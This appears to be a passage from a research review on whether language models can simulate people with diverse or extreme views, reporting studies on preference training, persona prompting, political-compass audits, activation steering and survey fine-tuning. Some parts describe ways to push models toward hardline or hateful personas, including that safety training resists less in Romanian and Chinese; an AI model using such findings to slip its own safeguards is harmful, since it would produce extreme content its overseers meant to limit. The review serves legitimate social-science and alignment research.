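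In one task, up to 150 simulated people each chose a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". If two people's choices for a word differ more than one person's two choices do, the people probably have different ideas about the word and aren't just giving noisy answers. In the other task, simulated people compared animals, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and made similar comparisons between politicians. Murthy and colleagues used these judgements to estimate how likely it was that people had more than one concept of each animal or politician.

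No model was as diverse as people on the colour task, and on the other task only a few models without preference training were. Models with preference training were generally less diverse than the matching models without it, although this didn't always hold for the Gemma models. People also differed more about politicians than about animals, a pattern the models mostly didn't reproduce.

Raters probably wouldn't disapprove of linking "optimism" with an unusual colour, so this loss of variety supports the idea that preference training can make answers rare even when nobody objects to them. It also means that allowing a model to express offensive views wouldn't by itself restore the variety that silicon sampling needs.

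### What strategic games suggest about the cause

Aligned models might simulate people poorly because post-training damages their general ability to predict human behaviour. Shapira and colleagues tested this by comparing 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. The participants divided a sum of money, decided whether to trust a seller, haggled over a price, or played repeated games of cooperation and coordination. Before each decision, a model received the rules and the history of the game. Shapira and colleagues correlated the probability it gave to each option with what the person did.

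The comparison excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the available options or neither predicted people well. Of the remaining 235 pairs, base models won 213 and aligned models won 22. The prompt format doesn't seem to explain this, since base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same text. Instructing the models to act as a selfish person didn't close the gap.

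Aligned models did better when people made a single decision:

| Type of decision | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The aligned models led by 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 in lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

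Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. A general loss of ability doesn't fit the results, because it would have made aligned models worse at all of these tasks. In one-shot games, people fairly often choose the textbook solution, and aligned models' predictions were closer to that solution than base models' were. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, which raters are less likely to approve of.

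This is good evidence against a general loss, but weaker evidence that approval is the cause, because nobody measured which moves raters would have approved of. Base models might also do better on the longer games because they are better at continuing a pattern, such as one player's habit of rejecting low offers. That advantage would also be absent in the first round and grow as the history gets longer. Shapira and colleagues leave open which features of repeated play give base models their lead.

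The study also offers little direct evidence about opinions. Survey questions usually resemble one-shot decisions, where aligned models did better, but raters would mark down many honest answers to them, which should favour base models. Predicting that someone will reject an unfair offer is also quite different from expressing that person's view of immigrants.

### Answering as people and estimating percentages

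Two recent studies compared base and aligned models on opinions, and their results depend on what the researcher asks the model to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, in which the model answers as one person at a time, from estimation, in which it states what percentage of a group would choose each answer. The study tested three pairs of open models on 59 Pew questions about the economy, for the public as a whole and for six groups, including Republicans and very liberal people.

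The table gives the average share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one. Splitting the answers equally among the options would give an error of 27.1%.

| Model | Base, emulation | Aligned, emulation | Base, estimation | Aligned, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
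| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Base models were clearly better at emulation, while aligned models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. But the base models' emulation was hardly more accurate than an equal split. They did better on a measure that gives partial credit for nearby answers on a scale, beating the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that, when emulating groups, the base models produced differences between them about 70% as large as the real ones, while the aligned models produced differences about twice as large. These correspond roughly to settings of 0.7 and 2 on the dial from the previous section. Post-training widened the gaps between groups but made individual responses far more alike. The overlap in pairs of neighbouring words was 8 to 14 times as high between the aligned models' responses as between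 the base models', even though the aligned models ran at a temperature of 1.5.

Aligned models can estimate opinions that they rarely express, so post-training doesn't seem to remove much information about what people think. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an aligned model simulates an assistant playing a person, rather than simulating the person directly, and that this extra step makes the responses more alike. A simpler possibility is that post-training concentrates probability on fewer responses whatever the task. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

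*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict people's answers in 20 datasets about opinions, moral choices and other behaviour. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means a prediction no better than an equal split across the answer options. Ten models scored below 0. The best aligned model scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. But *SimBench* asked the aligned models to state percentages and read the base models' answers from their probabilities, so the comparison favours aligned models if they are better at estimation.

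Their more useful finding is that training models to follow instructions helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on questions where people are divided. They think this is because the training makes models better at following the task but also makes their predictions too concentrated.

A model can score well on questions with broad agreement by predicting only the majority's answer, so a better score there doesn't show that the model can still express fringe views. Asking an aligned model for percentages may recover the share of people who dissent, but the researcher still has no simulated dissenters to question about their reasons. A base model may be better for that purpose, but developers of the most capable models don't release the base versions, so outside researchers can't check whether the same trade-off holds for those models.

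## How far can prompts move a model towards extreme positions?

Post-training makes some opinions rare, but a prompt can make them common again. Prompting is often the only way researchers can steer the most capable commercial models. In recent tests, prompts moved most models far along political and moral scales, sometimes almost to the end. The models had more trouble with unusual combinations of positions. The tests also didn't compare the models with people who really hold extreme views, which is the comparison that matters most for silicon sampling.

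### Measuring the reachable range

To find the range of positions a model can reach, a researcher first measures its baseline, the position it takes on some scale when the prompt doesn't say whom to answer as. The researcher then adds a steering prompt, asks the same questions and measures how far the answers moved. Stronger prompts show whether the model keeps moving or stops, and prompts for the opposite position show whether one end of the scale is easier to reach.

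Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, turned this procedure into an index. They took statements typical of people with some trait, such as agreeableness, and told a model to treat one or more of them as its principles. The model then said whether it would make various other statements about the same trait. From the answers, the team estimated a profile, which describes how likely the model is to answer as someone with the trait would. The index for steering towards the trait is:

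[d(baseline, maximum) − d(steered, maximum)] / d(minimum, maximum)

Here d is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one profile into another. The maximum is the profile of a model whose answers all fit the trait, and the minimum is the profile of one whose answers all go against it. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the model moves the wrong way. For steering away from the trait, the minimum replaces the maximum in the numerator.

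If each profile is a single number from 0 to 1, the index is the distance moved. Suppose a model starts at 0.80 for agreeableness, and prompts can raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.30. The index is 0.15 upwards and 0.50 downwards, but the prompts covered 75% of the 0.20 available above the starting point and 63% of the 0.80 below it. The larger downward index therefore doesn't show that the model is easier to make disagreeable, because a model that starts near one end of the scale will nearly always have a larger index towards the other.

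This may partly explain why most of the six small models Miehling and colleagues tested moved further away from traits than towards them. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B moved 0.22 on average towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Extra statements usually moved a model further, but with diminishing effect, and sometimes moved it back.

### Political personas of increasing strength

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, run in May 2026 on seven commercial models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The test used a 70-statement questionnaire modelled on online political quizzes and scored from 0 to 100 on each of four axes: economic policy, government power, social tradition and foreign policy. Each model answered ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas. The personas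 covered four positions (economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each in three strengths from moderate to radical or hardline.

The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, while average differences between the models accounted for less than 3%. These figures are high partly because the team chose personas that were far apart. But a model that refused to take on certain personas would have stood out, and none did. The average distance a model moved across the 12 personas ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek v3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max.

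The table shows averages for the strongest version of each persona. The distance moved combines the economic and tradition axes, while the distance left uses only one (economic for the first two personas, tradition for the others).

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance left to the end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
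| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Right-wing personas moved the models farther along the economic axis than left-wing personas did, but left-wing personas brought them closer to the end of the scale. Six of the seven models started on the economic left and all seven on the progressive side, so they were farther from the right-wing and authoritarian ends. Bućan and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of models being easier to steer rightwards may only reflect where the models started.

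On the axis for government power, the models moved further towards the authoritarian end than the libertarian end, even relative to the room they had in each direction, so starting positions don't fully explain the difference. They started at about 56 on average, where 0 is the most authoritarian score. The hardline authoritarian persona took them down to about 6, which is 89% of the available distance, and the radical libertarian one took them up by 29 points, which is 67%. The wording of the personas or the scoring of the questionnaire could be responsible.

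Stronger wording didn't always move a model further. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the most radical left-wing persona than with the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may begin to limit the shift at that point, or that the models had reached the limit of what they learned in training, but their data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The models weren't defaulting to neutral answers, which dropped from 38% of the total at baseline to 2% with the radical left-wing persona.

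Different models also tended to change their answers on the same questions. With the hardline authoritarian persona, the correlation between two models' changes across the 70 questions averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the moderate version. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a simulated extremist is accurate, since the models may all have learned the same stereotype.

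### Combinations of positions

In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues asked for two positions at once, including incongruous pairs such as economically left-wing and socially traditional. They plotted each model's average position for the four possible combinations and joined the points into a four-sided shape. The share of the whole square that this shape covers is a rough measure of the model's range. A model that stopped 20 points short of every edge would cover 36% of the square (0.6 × 0.6).

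The seven models covered 13–39% of the square formed by the economic and government axes, and 11–33% of the square formed by the economic and tradition axes. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered at most about 15% of either square. These three tended to stay close to their baselines when the prompt asked for a combination of positions, although each had moved by more than 20 points on average with the simpler personas.

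All seven models came closer to the familiar combinations, left-progressive and right-traditional, than to the other two corners, by 6 to 13 points on average. They also added positions the prompt didn't specify. For example, a persona described only as right-wing and authoritarian moved every model to the traditional side as well. The questionnaire may explain some of this, because one answer can count towards several axes, which makes certain corners impossible to reach with any set of answers.

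Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a particularly clear gap. They gave eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models answered in 14 languages, with many variations in prompt wording and order. The personas in the prompts covered the test's four quadrants and its centre.

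Debevc and colleagues measured how consistently models followed a persona by calculating the share of answers that leaned in the persona's direction. Answering without regard to content would give 50%. With the authoritarian-left persona, 74% of economic answers leaned left, but only 48% of social answers leaned authoritarian. These averages exclude the smallest model, which scored 50% with every persona. The models could give authoritarian answers in other roles. Gemma 3 27B, for example, did so on 81% of social questions as an authoritarian right-winger, but on only 53% as an authoritarian left-winger.

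Refusals weren't the cause, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the models' explanations for these answers. One Gemma model rejected a statement about racial superiority, citing socialist equality and class solidarity. Another favoured rehabilitating criminals because poverty contributes to crime. Both answers score as libertarian on the quiz, but a real authoritarian leftist might well give the first while also wanting to ban opposition newspapers. Answers from such people would be needed to tell whether the models or the quiz misrepresents them.

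### Labels that move a model the wrong way

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies by number of answers. The team had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 synthetic personas, most described by an occupation or interest, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The four models with 7–8 billion parameters covered 14–35% of the compass, and the three with 70 billion or more covered 37–49%. The team then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona and repeated the test.

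The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The largest models moved about 5 points to the right and 7 towards authority, on axes that run from −10 to 10. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects on these models, which already leaned left-libertarian. But it moved three of the four small models to the economic right, by as much as 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

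An earlier study by some of the same researchers makes this result harder to interpret. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) used the same label with the same four small models and the same collection of personas. The table compares the average economic shifts; negative numbers mean movement to the left.

| Model | 2024 study | 2025 study |
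|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four models changed direction between the two studies. The later study tidied the persona descriptions first, and its procedure may have differed in other ways. Rewording the task as a check moved the models' average economic positions by about half a point at most, which is too little to explain the reversal for Qwen or Zephyr. Neither study reliably shows whether a particular small model moves left or right when given this label.

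The labels also changed how much the personas differed from one another. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the left-libertarian label made personas with different backgrounds answer much more alike, reducing their average distance from the centre of the group from 1.4 points to 0.7. The right-authoritarian label increased that distance to 2.3.

### Steering on values and rights

Political questionnaires cover only some of the values a person might hold. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 32 values, duties and rights, such as benevolence, hedonism and security. The prompts asked the model to answer as someone who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected one of these. The model then responded to 500 questions and scenarios in its own words.

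Scoring such responses is difficult. When different language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore had a model rank each response among five reference texts whose scores they had already estimated. In the simplest version of their method, with only two texts whose underlying scores are a and b, the probability that the first ranks higher is:

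eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% with a one-point advantage. The team chose the scores that made the observed rankings most likely, then converted them to the scale from −10 to 10. Ranking cut the disagreement about direction to 29%, which is still high.

The models fell into three groups:

- **Weakly steerable:** Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence.
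- **Moderately steerable:** Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral Small 3.1 moved clearly towards values and less far away from them.
- **Strongly steerable:** Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions.

The range also depended on the value. Hardly any prompt changed how much the models favoured conformity. Prompts could make them favour hedonism but not reject it, and their support for security started so high that prompts could mostly only lower it. When the prompt set five values at once, the one marked as strongly held dominated, and support for values the persona was supposed to reject usually weakened without becoming opposition. This is a problem for simulating someone whose hostility to one value matters as much as their devotion to another.

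In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues tested positions that many people would find more troubling. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, and had GPT-4.1 score models' written responses from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). They gave the models two personas, a staunch defender of individual rights and a staunch defender of government authority.

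In English, the average gap between the two personas was 3.1 points out of a possible 4. A model's default opinions are a poor guide to what a prompt can make it say. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had one of the lowest scores without a persona, at 2.3, but scored close to 5 as the defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 in the same role.

Claude resisted less in Romanian and Chinese, the other two languages tested, whereas the models as a group were easiest to steer in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training, which may have been most extensive in English, doesn't fully carry over to other languages. Translation could also have contributed, because the team used machine translation for the scenarios and translated the responses back into English before scoring them. Either way, a test in one language can underestimate how far prompts can move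 a model in another.

### Why the end of the scale is the wrong target

These experiments show that ordinary role descriptions can get many models to give answers at or near the end of a scale. They are much weaker evidence that the models simulate people with extreme views accurately, partly because the prompts reveal so much about the expected answers. A model told that collective ownership is the only moral way to organise production needs little knowledge of revolutionaries to agree that the state should own more industry. To simulate revolutionaries, it would also have to know what they think about topics the prompt doesn't mention.

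The audits also treat the end of the scale as the target, although no one has shown that real extremists score there. Suppose hardline authoritarians average 20 on an axis where 0 is the most authoritarian score. A model that scores 6, the models' average in the audit, would exaggerate the group's views by 14 points, yet the audit would rate it as closer to the target than a model that matched the group at 20.

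Quizzes like the Political Compass make the problem worse because very different answers can produce the same score. Someone with mild opinions on everything can score in the centre, and so can someone whose strong opinions point in opposite directions. A model that ignores the statements can also score there, as the smallest Gemma model did. The order of the options alone can also move a model's score away from the centre. Debevc and colleagues calculated that always choosing the first option, "strongly disagree", gives a score of 4.4 towards authoritarian on the social axis.

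A strong answer doesn't necessarily express an extreme view either, since "strongly agree" can be an ordinary response to a mild statement. The quiz also may not ask about the views that define an extremist group. Some apparent extremism is just a tendency to agree. When one version of the instructions discouraged models from questioning the statements, agreement with a claim of racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale, but agreement with a statement in favour of astrology rose by almost as much, 1.2 steps.

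Quiz answers may not carry over to other tasks. Samway and colleagues found that some models took noticeably different positions on the same scenarios depending on whether they chose a number or wrote a response. The Political Compass has also been online since 2001, so a model may have learned how people of various political types answer it, or are said to, without being able to predict their answers to new questions.

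### What a comparison with real extremists would need

The existing checks against human data don't fill this gap. Bernardelle and colleagues state that their personas don't represent any real population. Kim and colleagues used survey data and found that describing groups by their values improved three models' predictions of the groups' answers by 2 to 5 percentage points on average. But the groups were broad, defined by traits such as religion or income, and the models predicted only each group's most common answer, which doesn't test whether a model can simulate dissenters.

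A proper test would start with people who hold the view in question, and finding enough of them is expensive. A researcher needs about 385 of them to estimate how they split on another question to within 5 percentage points. If 2% of the population holds the view, a random survey would need to reach more than 19,000 people. Recruiting through organisations or online forums would be cheaper, but it would miss people who hold the view privately.

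The researcher also has to make sure that these people mean what they say. Suppose a survey of 10,000 includes 200 people who hold the view and 300 who click answers at random. If the question has four options, about 75 of the random clickers will choose "strongly agree", making up 27% of those who appear to hold the view. Other people who hold the view will hide it out of shame or fear. Asking about it in several ways, and again some weeks later, would catch many of the random clickers but fewer of those who hide their opinions.

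The survey should then cover much more than the extreme view, with questions about ordinary subjects, such as pensions, schools and trust in neighbours, and space for people to explain their opinions in their own words. The researcher can put some of a person's answers, including the extreme one, in the persona prompt and keep the rest back for the model to predict. This would test whether the model can predict which other beliefs go with the view and how much its holders disagree, and whether the model's explanations resemble theirs.

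The results also need baselines for comparison. One is the average answer of the whole population, which in Ratto's study was closer to groups' actual answers than the models' answers were. Another is a set of guesses by people who don't hold the view, predicting how those who do would answer. Comparing the model's answers with these guesses would show whether it misportrays the people who hold the view.

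## What methods widen the range of people a model can simulate?

Researchers can widen the range of people a model can simulate by changing its input text, the probabilities used to pick each word, the numbers it computes internally, or its parameters. Methods of all four kinds have made simulations more varied or more accurate in tests. But none of the tests singled out people with fringe views, and hardly any compared a model's extreme answers with those of real people.

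### Longer life stories

One method is to write a richer persona prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) wanted personas that answer as a group's members do, instead of as outsiders imagine they do. They had base models write fictional life stories in the form of interviews. The model answered open-ended questions from an American oral-history project one at a time, with its earlier answers in view. An aligned model rejected any answer that contradicted the story or contained stray text such as computer code, but it didn't judge the opinions. The team produced about 40,000 stories, asked each fictional person for their age, education, income, race, gender and party, and matched them to real survey respondents.

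One test used a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows results for the base model Mistral Small. The gap is the difference between a party's ratings of itself and its opponents' ratings of it, and the error is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers.

| Persona prompt | Gap, Democrats | Gap, Republicans | Error, Democrats | Error, Republicans |
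|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 1.61 | – | – |
| Demographic questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.174 | 0.215 |
| Life story from a single question | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| Life story from an interview | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.080 | 0.136 |

Most of the improvement came from having any life story. The interviews helped a larger model, Mixtral, much more, raising the gap for Democrats from 0.71 to 1.26. With two Qwen models, however, the shorter stories came closer to the real gap for Democrats. In a different test, rejecting contradictory and irrelevant answers cut the error by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

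Kang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an aligned model, with an earlier method in which the model first summarises a person's outlook and then reasons about their likely answer. The average gaps, 1.26 and 1.49, were fairly close to the real ones, but GPT-4o rarely chose the strongest options, such as "a lot more immoral", so the simulation missed the most hostile partisans. The reported effect sizes imply that its answers varied only about half as much as real people's.

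The test covered hostility between two large parties, which is often extreme but not fringe. The stories also depend on what base models tend to write, so a kind of life that comes up once in 10,000 stories would appear only about four times among 40,000. A researcher could ask every fictional person about a fringe view and keep those who hold it, but that group would reflect the model's idea of who holds the view.

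### Base models with a supervisor

Base models sometimes drift off the subject or lose track of what a person wants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to control this without losing variety. It describes a base model as a mixture of speakers. The text so far makes some speakers more likely than others, and generating a reply amounts to picking a speaker and writing what that speaker would say. A short list of traits fits many people, so one reply might mention children and the next might rule them out. To keep simulating the same person, the researcher has to add each new fact to the prompt.

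In a tandem model, a base model writes several possible replies and an aligned model chooses one without rewriting it. One study tested how well models could continue real people's side of English conversations, using seven pairs of base and aligned models. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity to human text, base models scored 0.95–0.97 across three collections of conversations. Aligned models scored much lower, and the tandem model did about as well as the base models.

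In a travel-planning task, aligned models simulating users mentioned too many preferences at once. Each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. Real people mentioned about 0.9 preferences per message and base models 0.9–1.2, but aligned models averaged 2.8–6.6. Political personas that express their hatred of the other party in every conversation have the same fault.

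The choice of supervisor could narrow the range again. Suppose 5% of the base model's replies express a hateful view that fits the persona, and the supervisor picks from eight replies but prefers any that leave the view out. It would then choose a reply with that view only when all eight express it, or about once in 26 billion choices. Kang and colleagues note that a supervisor could filter out harmful content, but that realistic simulations of online communities may need it. They didn't test surveys or determine which populations base models under-represent.

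### Strengthening the persona word by word

Software can also amplify a persona prompt's effect while the model writes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, compute the probabilities for each token twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the two:

q(x) ∝ p(x | persona) × [p(x | persona) / p(x | default)]^α

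Here x is a possible next token and α is the strength. At α = 0, the model behaves as usual. Higher values favour tokens that the persona prompt makes more likely than the default prompt does.

Suppose a question has two answers, one of them hostile. The model gives the hostile answer 1% of the time by default and 10% of the time with the persona prompt. Setting α to 1 raises this to 55%, and setting it to 2 raises it to 93%. If 40% of the real group would give the hostile answer, α should be about 0.75. The researcher needs real answers from the group to find that value, and another question may need a different one.

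Dong and colleagues tested five open models on the prompt steerability index from the previous section, adding the scores for steering towards and away from a trait. Every model's score rose when the persona was described in a single statement. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 0.60 to 0.73 at α = 2. The gains were smaller with five statements, where the scores were already 0.85 or higher.

The method also helped models imitate people who know less than the models do. When told to answer maths problems as a weak student, Qwen2.5 14B got 91% right with an ordinary prompt, but only 11% at α = 2. Its accuracy as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. On this test, fewer correct answers from the weak student count as better, so a model that got everything wrong would score perfectly, even though real weak students solve some problems.

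### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. In activation steering, researchers add another list of numbers to the hidden state while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the hidden state, d is a direction associated with a value, and α sets the strength. To find d, researchers commonly run the model on many questions, once with a prompt that emphasises the value and once with a neutral prompt, and average the differences between the two hidden states. The model's parameters stay the same.

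Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tested whether steering a model towards one value also changes others. They steered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 200 climate questions towards accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Another model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which emphasised a given value more. If steering had no effect on that value, the steered answer would be chosen about 50% of the time.

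| Method | Intended value | Other values | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that existing methods raise all values together instead of just the intended one. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because with ordinary steering the intended value rose only slightly and the other values didn't rise on average. Their claim fits better for sets of eight or ten values, where the others rose about 3.5 points more than the intended one.

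They trace the problem to overlap between the directions. On a larger Llama model, this overlap was mostly 0.70 to 0.85, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two directions overlap by 0.8, moving the hidden state one unit along the first also moves it 0.8 units along the second. The correction subtracts some of the second direction to cancel this. Adding 2.78 units of the first and subtracting 2.22 of the second moves the hidden state 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 ≈ 1 unit along the first and 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 ≈ 0 units along the second.

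In the experiment, 6.5 of the 8.1 points gained came from pushing the other values below 50%. That could introduce a new error into a simulation, since someone who cares a lot about social justice doesn't necessarily care less about accuracy. Telling the model to emphasise the value produced a difference of 16.9 points, about the same as corrected steering, and combining the two produced 27.7. The team also tested medical ethics, but not extreme positions.

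Another solution is to steer towards one value at a time. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) starts with 31 values, selects the six most relevant to a question and generates a separate response for each. Another model then combines the responses. On a set of general benchmarks, the combined answers were at a distance of 0.25 from the human distribution, compared with 0.38 for a method based on persona prompts. When the task was to reflect one requested perspective, both methods were about 37% accurate. Steering values separately was therefore better than persona prompts for representing a mixture of views, but no better for simulating a particular kind of person.

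### Training on people's answers

Further training can change the model more lastingly. Chu and colleagues' dual-stream method for incongruous personas trains vectors that are added to the prompt but don't correspond to words, along with small matrices that adjust the model's calculations. Training alternates between two tasks. The first moves the model's internal summary of a persona closer to the person's real answer than to the other options, and the second trains the model to produce that answer. Without the comparison between options, Llama's accuracy on politics fell from 48.4% to 13.8%, the same as with a prompt alone. On religion, even the full method did slightly worse than a prompt alone. The people used for training and testing answered the same 12 questions on each topic, so some of the overall gain may come from learning which answers are common.

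Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models to predict how whole groups answer. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 answer distributions. For each question, the prompt names one of 22 American groups, and training adjusts the model's probabilities q towards the group's real shares p by reducing:

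Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the amount by which log loss exceeds its minimum. The survey data explicitly identifies the group, unlike most pre-training text. Suh and colleagues also gave every group the same number of training examples.

On Pew questions left out of training, this method cut the error by at least 32% compared with the best prompt. For Llama 3 70B, the error fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Predicting an equal split across the answers would give an error of 0.178, and resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, a realistic lower limit. The models also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Training on only each group's most common answer was much less effective. The method doesn't teach a model which answers come from the same person.

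Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, use data that often keeps each person's answers together. They drew on more than 40 sources to create over 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, preferences between chatbot responses, poems and random numbers. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and write a description of it.
2. Put the person's questions and answers in random order after the description. In 20% of cases, leave the description out.
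3. Have the model predict each answer from everything before it.
4. Calculate log loss on the answers only, ignoring the description and the questions.
5. Adjust the parameters and move on to another task, going through the data only once.

For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers such a person might give. As more answers appear, it has to adapt to the individual. Training on the data only once reduces memorisation of particular answers, which would make the model overconfident.

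Sorensen and colleagues compared the resulting models with the base and aligned versions on tasks from sources not used in training. The table shows how far each model's answer distributions were from real ones on international survey questions (lower is better) and how accurately it predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey.

| Model | Distance: Spectrum / base / aligned | Accuracy: Spectrum / base / aligned |
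|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.077 / 0.094 / 0.270 | 42.6% / 42.1% / 40.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.090 / 0.088 / 0.274 | 44.3% / 41.1% / 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 / 0.108 / 0.163 | 41.7% / 41.6% / 39.4% |

Spectrum Tuning improves greatly on aligned models but only modestly on base models. Across 21 comparisons of answer distributions, it beat the base model in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in one. Its advantage over base models was clearer when the models had to follow a description without examples. Out of 100 responses to tasks with many valid answers, the Gemma model with Spectrum Tuning gave about 40 different valid ones, compared with 6 for the aligned version. Base models gave valid responses less than 20% of the time.

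The team also applied Spectrum Tuning to aligned models. The average distance from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models. Someone who can retrain the model therefore seems able to reverse much of the narrowing caused by post-training. But the tests didn't separate out fringe or extreme views, so they don't show whether retraining restores those too.

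### Do range and fidelity rise together?

Widening the range improves fidelity only until the simulated group matches the real one. The interviews in *Deep Binding* helped both when a simulated gap was too small and when it was too large. With Mistral Small, they increased hostility that had been far too low. Another test asked partisans to guess how the other party rates both sides, and people tend to exaggerate these ratings in both directions. For Republicans, the gap between guesses and actual ratings was 1.18 among real people, but 4.45 when Qwen2 72B received only demographic questions and answers. Interviews reduced the gap to 2.72 and the error in the answers from 0.253 to 0.165.

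Training on survey distributions can also make a model express a view more or less strongly, because the loss rises whether the model overstates or understates the view. Amplifying a persona prompt only pushes the model further from its default, so it can overshoot the real group's position. Chu and colleagues' training carries a similar risk, since it also increased exaggeration. A researcher who needs to simulate extreme views accurately should therefore prefer methods that use more information about real people, and check any amplification against those people's answers.

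### Groups too small for surveys

Survey training can cover fairly small groups. The 22 groups in Suh and colleagues' training data include atheists, Muslims and Hindus, who each made up less than 1% of respondents in one of the surveys. The trained models also improved on groups missing from the training data. Llama 2 7B's error fell from 0.208 to 0.107 for very conservative people and from 0.202 to 0.111 for very liberal people. These reductions closed more than half the gap to the realistic lower limit, compared with 42% for moderates.

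That is the closest these studies come to testing training on people at the end of a political scale. But the training data included conservatives and liberals, so the model only had to extend a pattern already in the data. A violent movement or a small sect may not be a stronger version of any group in that data. Suh and colleagues leave open when this kind of generalisation fails, and whether it works for combinations of traits such as race and religion.

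As groups get smaller, surveys soon contain too few of their answers to learn from. In a survey of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 0.6% of the population has about 60 members, and the standard error of a percentage near 50% is 6.5 points. A group that makes up one in 2,000 has about five members, and the standard error is 22 points. If a fifth of that group holds a view, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five does. Training on thousands of questions would average out some of this random error, but it can't correct for members who avoid surveys or hide their views. The survey also has to record what defines the group, and general surveys rarely include questions about membership in extremist movements.

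To train a model on such a group, researchers would have to recruit its members deliberately, which would cost as much as a proper test of simulated extremists. They would also need to keep some members and questions out of training to tell whether the model had learned how the group thinks or had only memorised the answers of the few people they found.

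## Does research need a model that can speak as an extremist?

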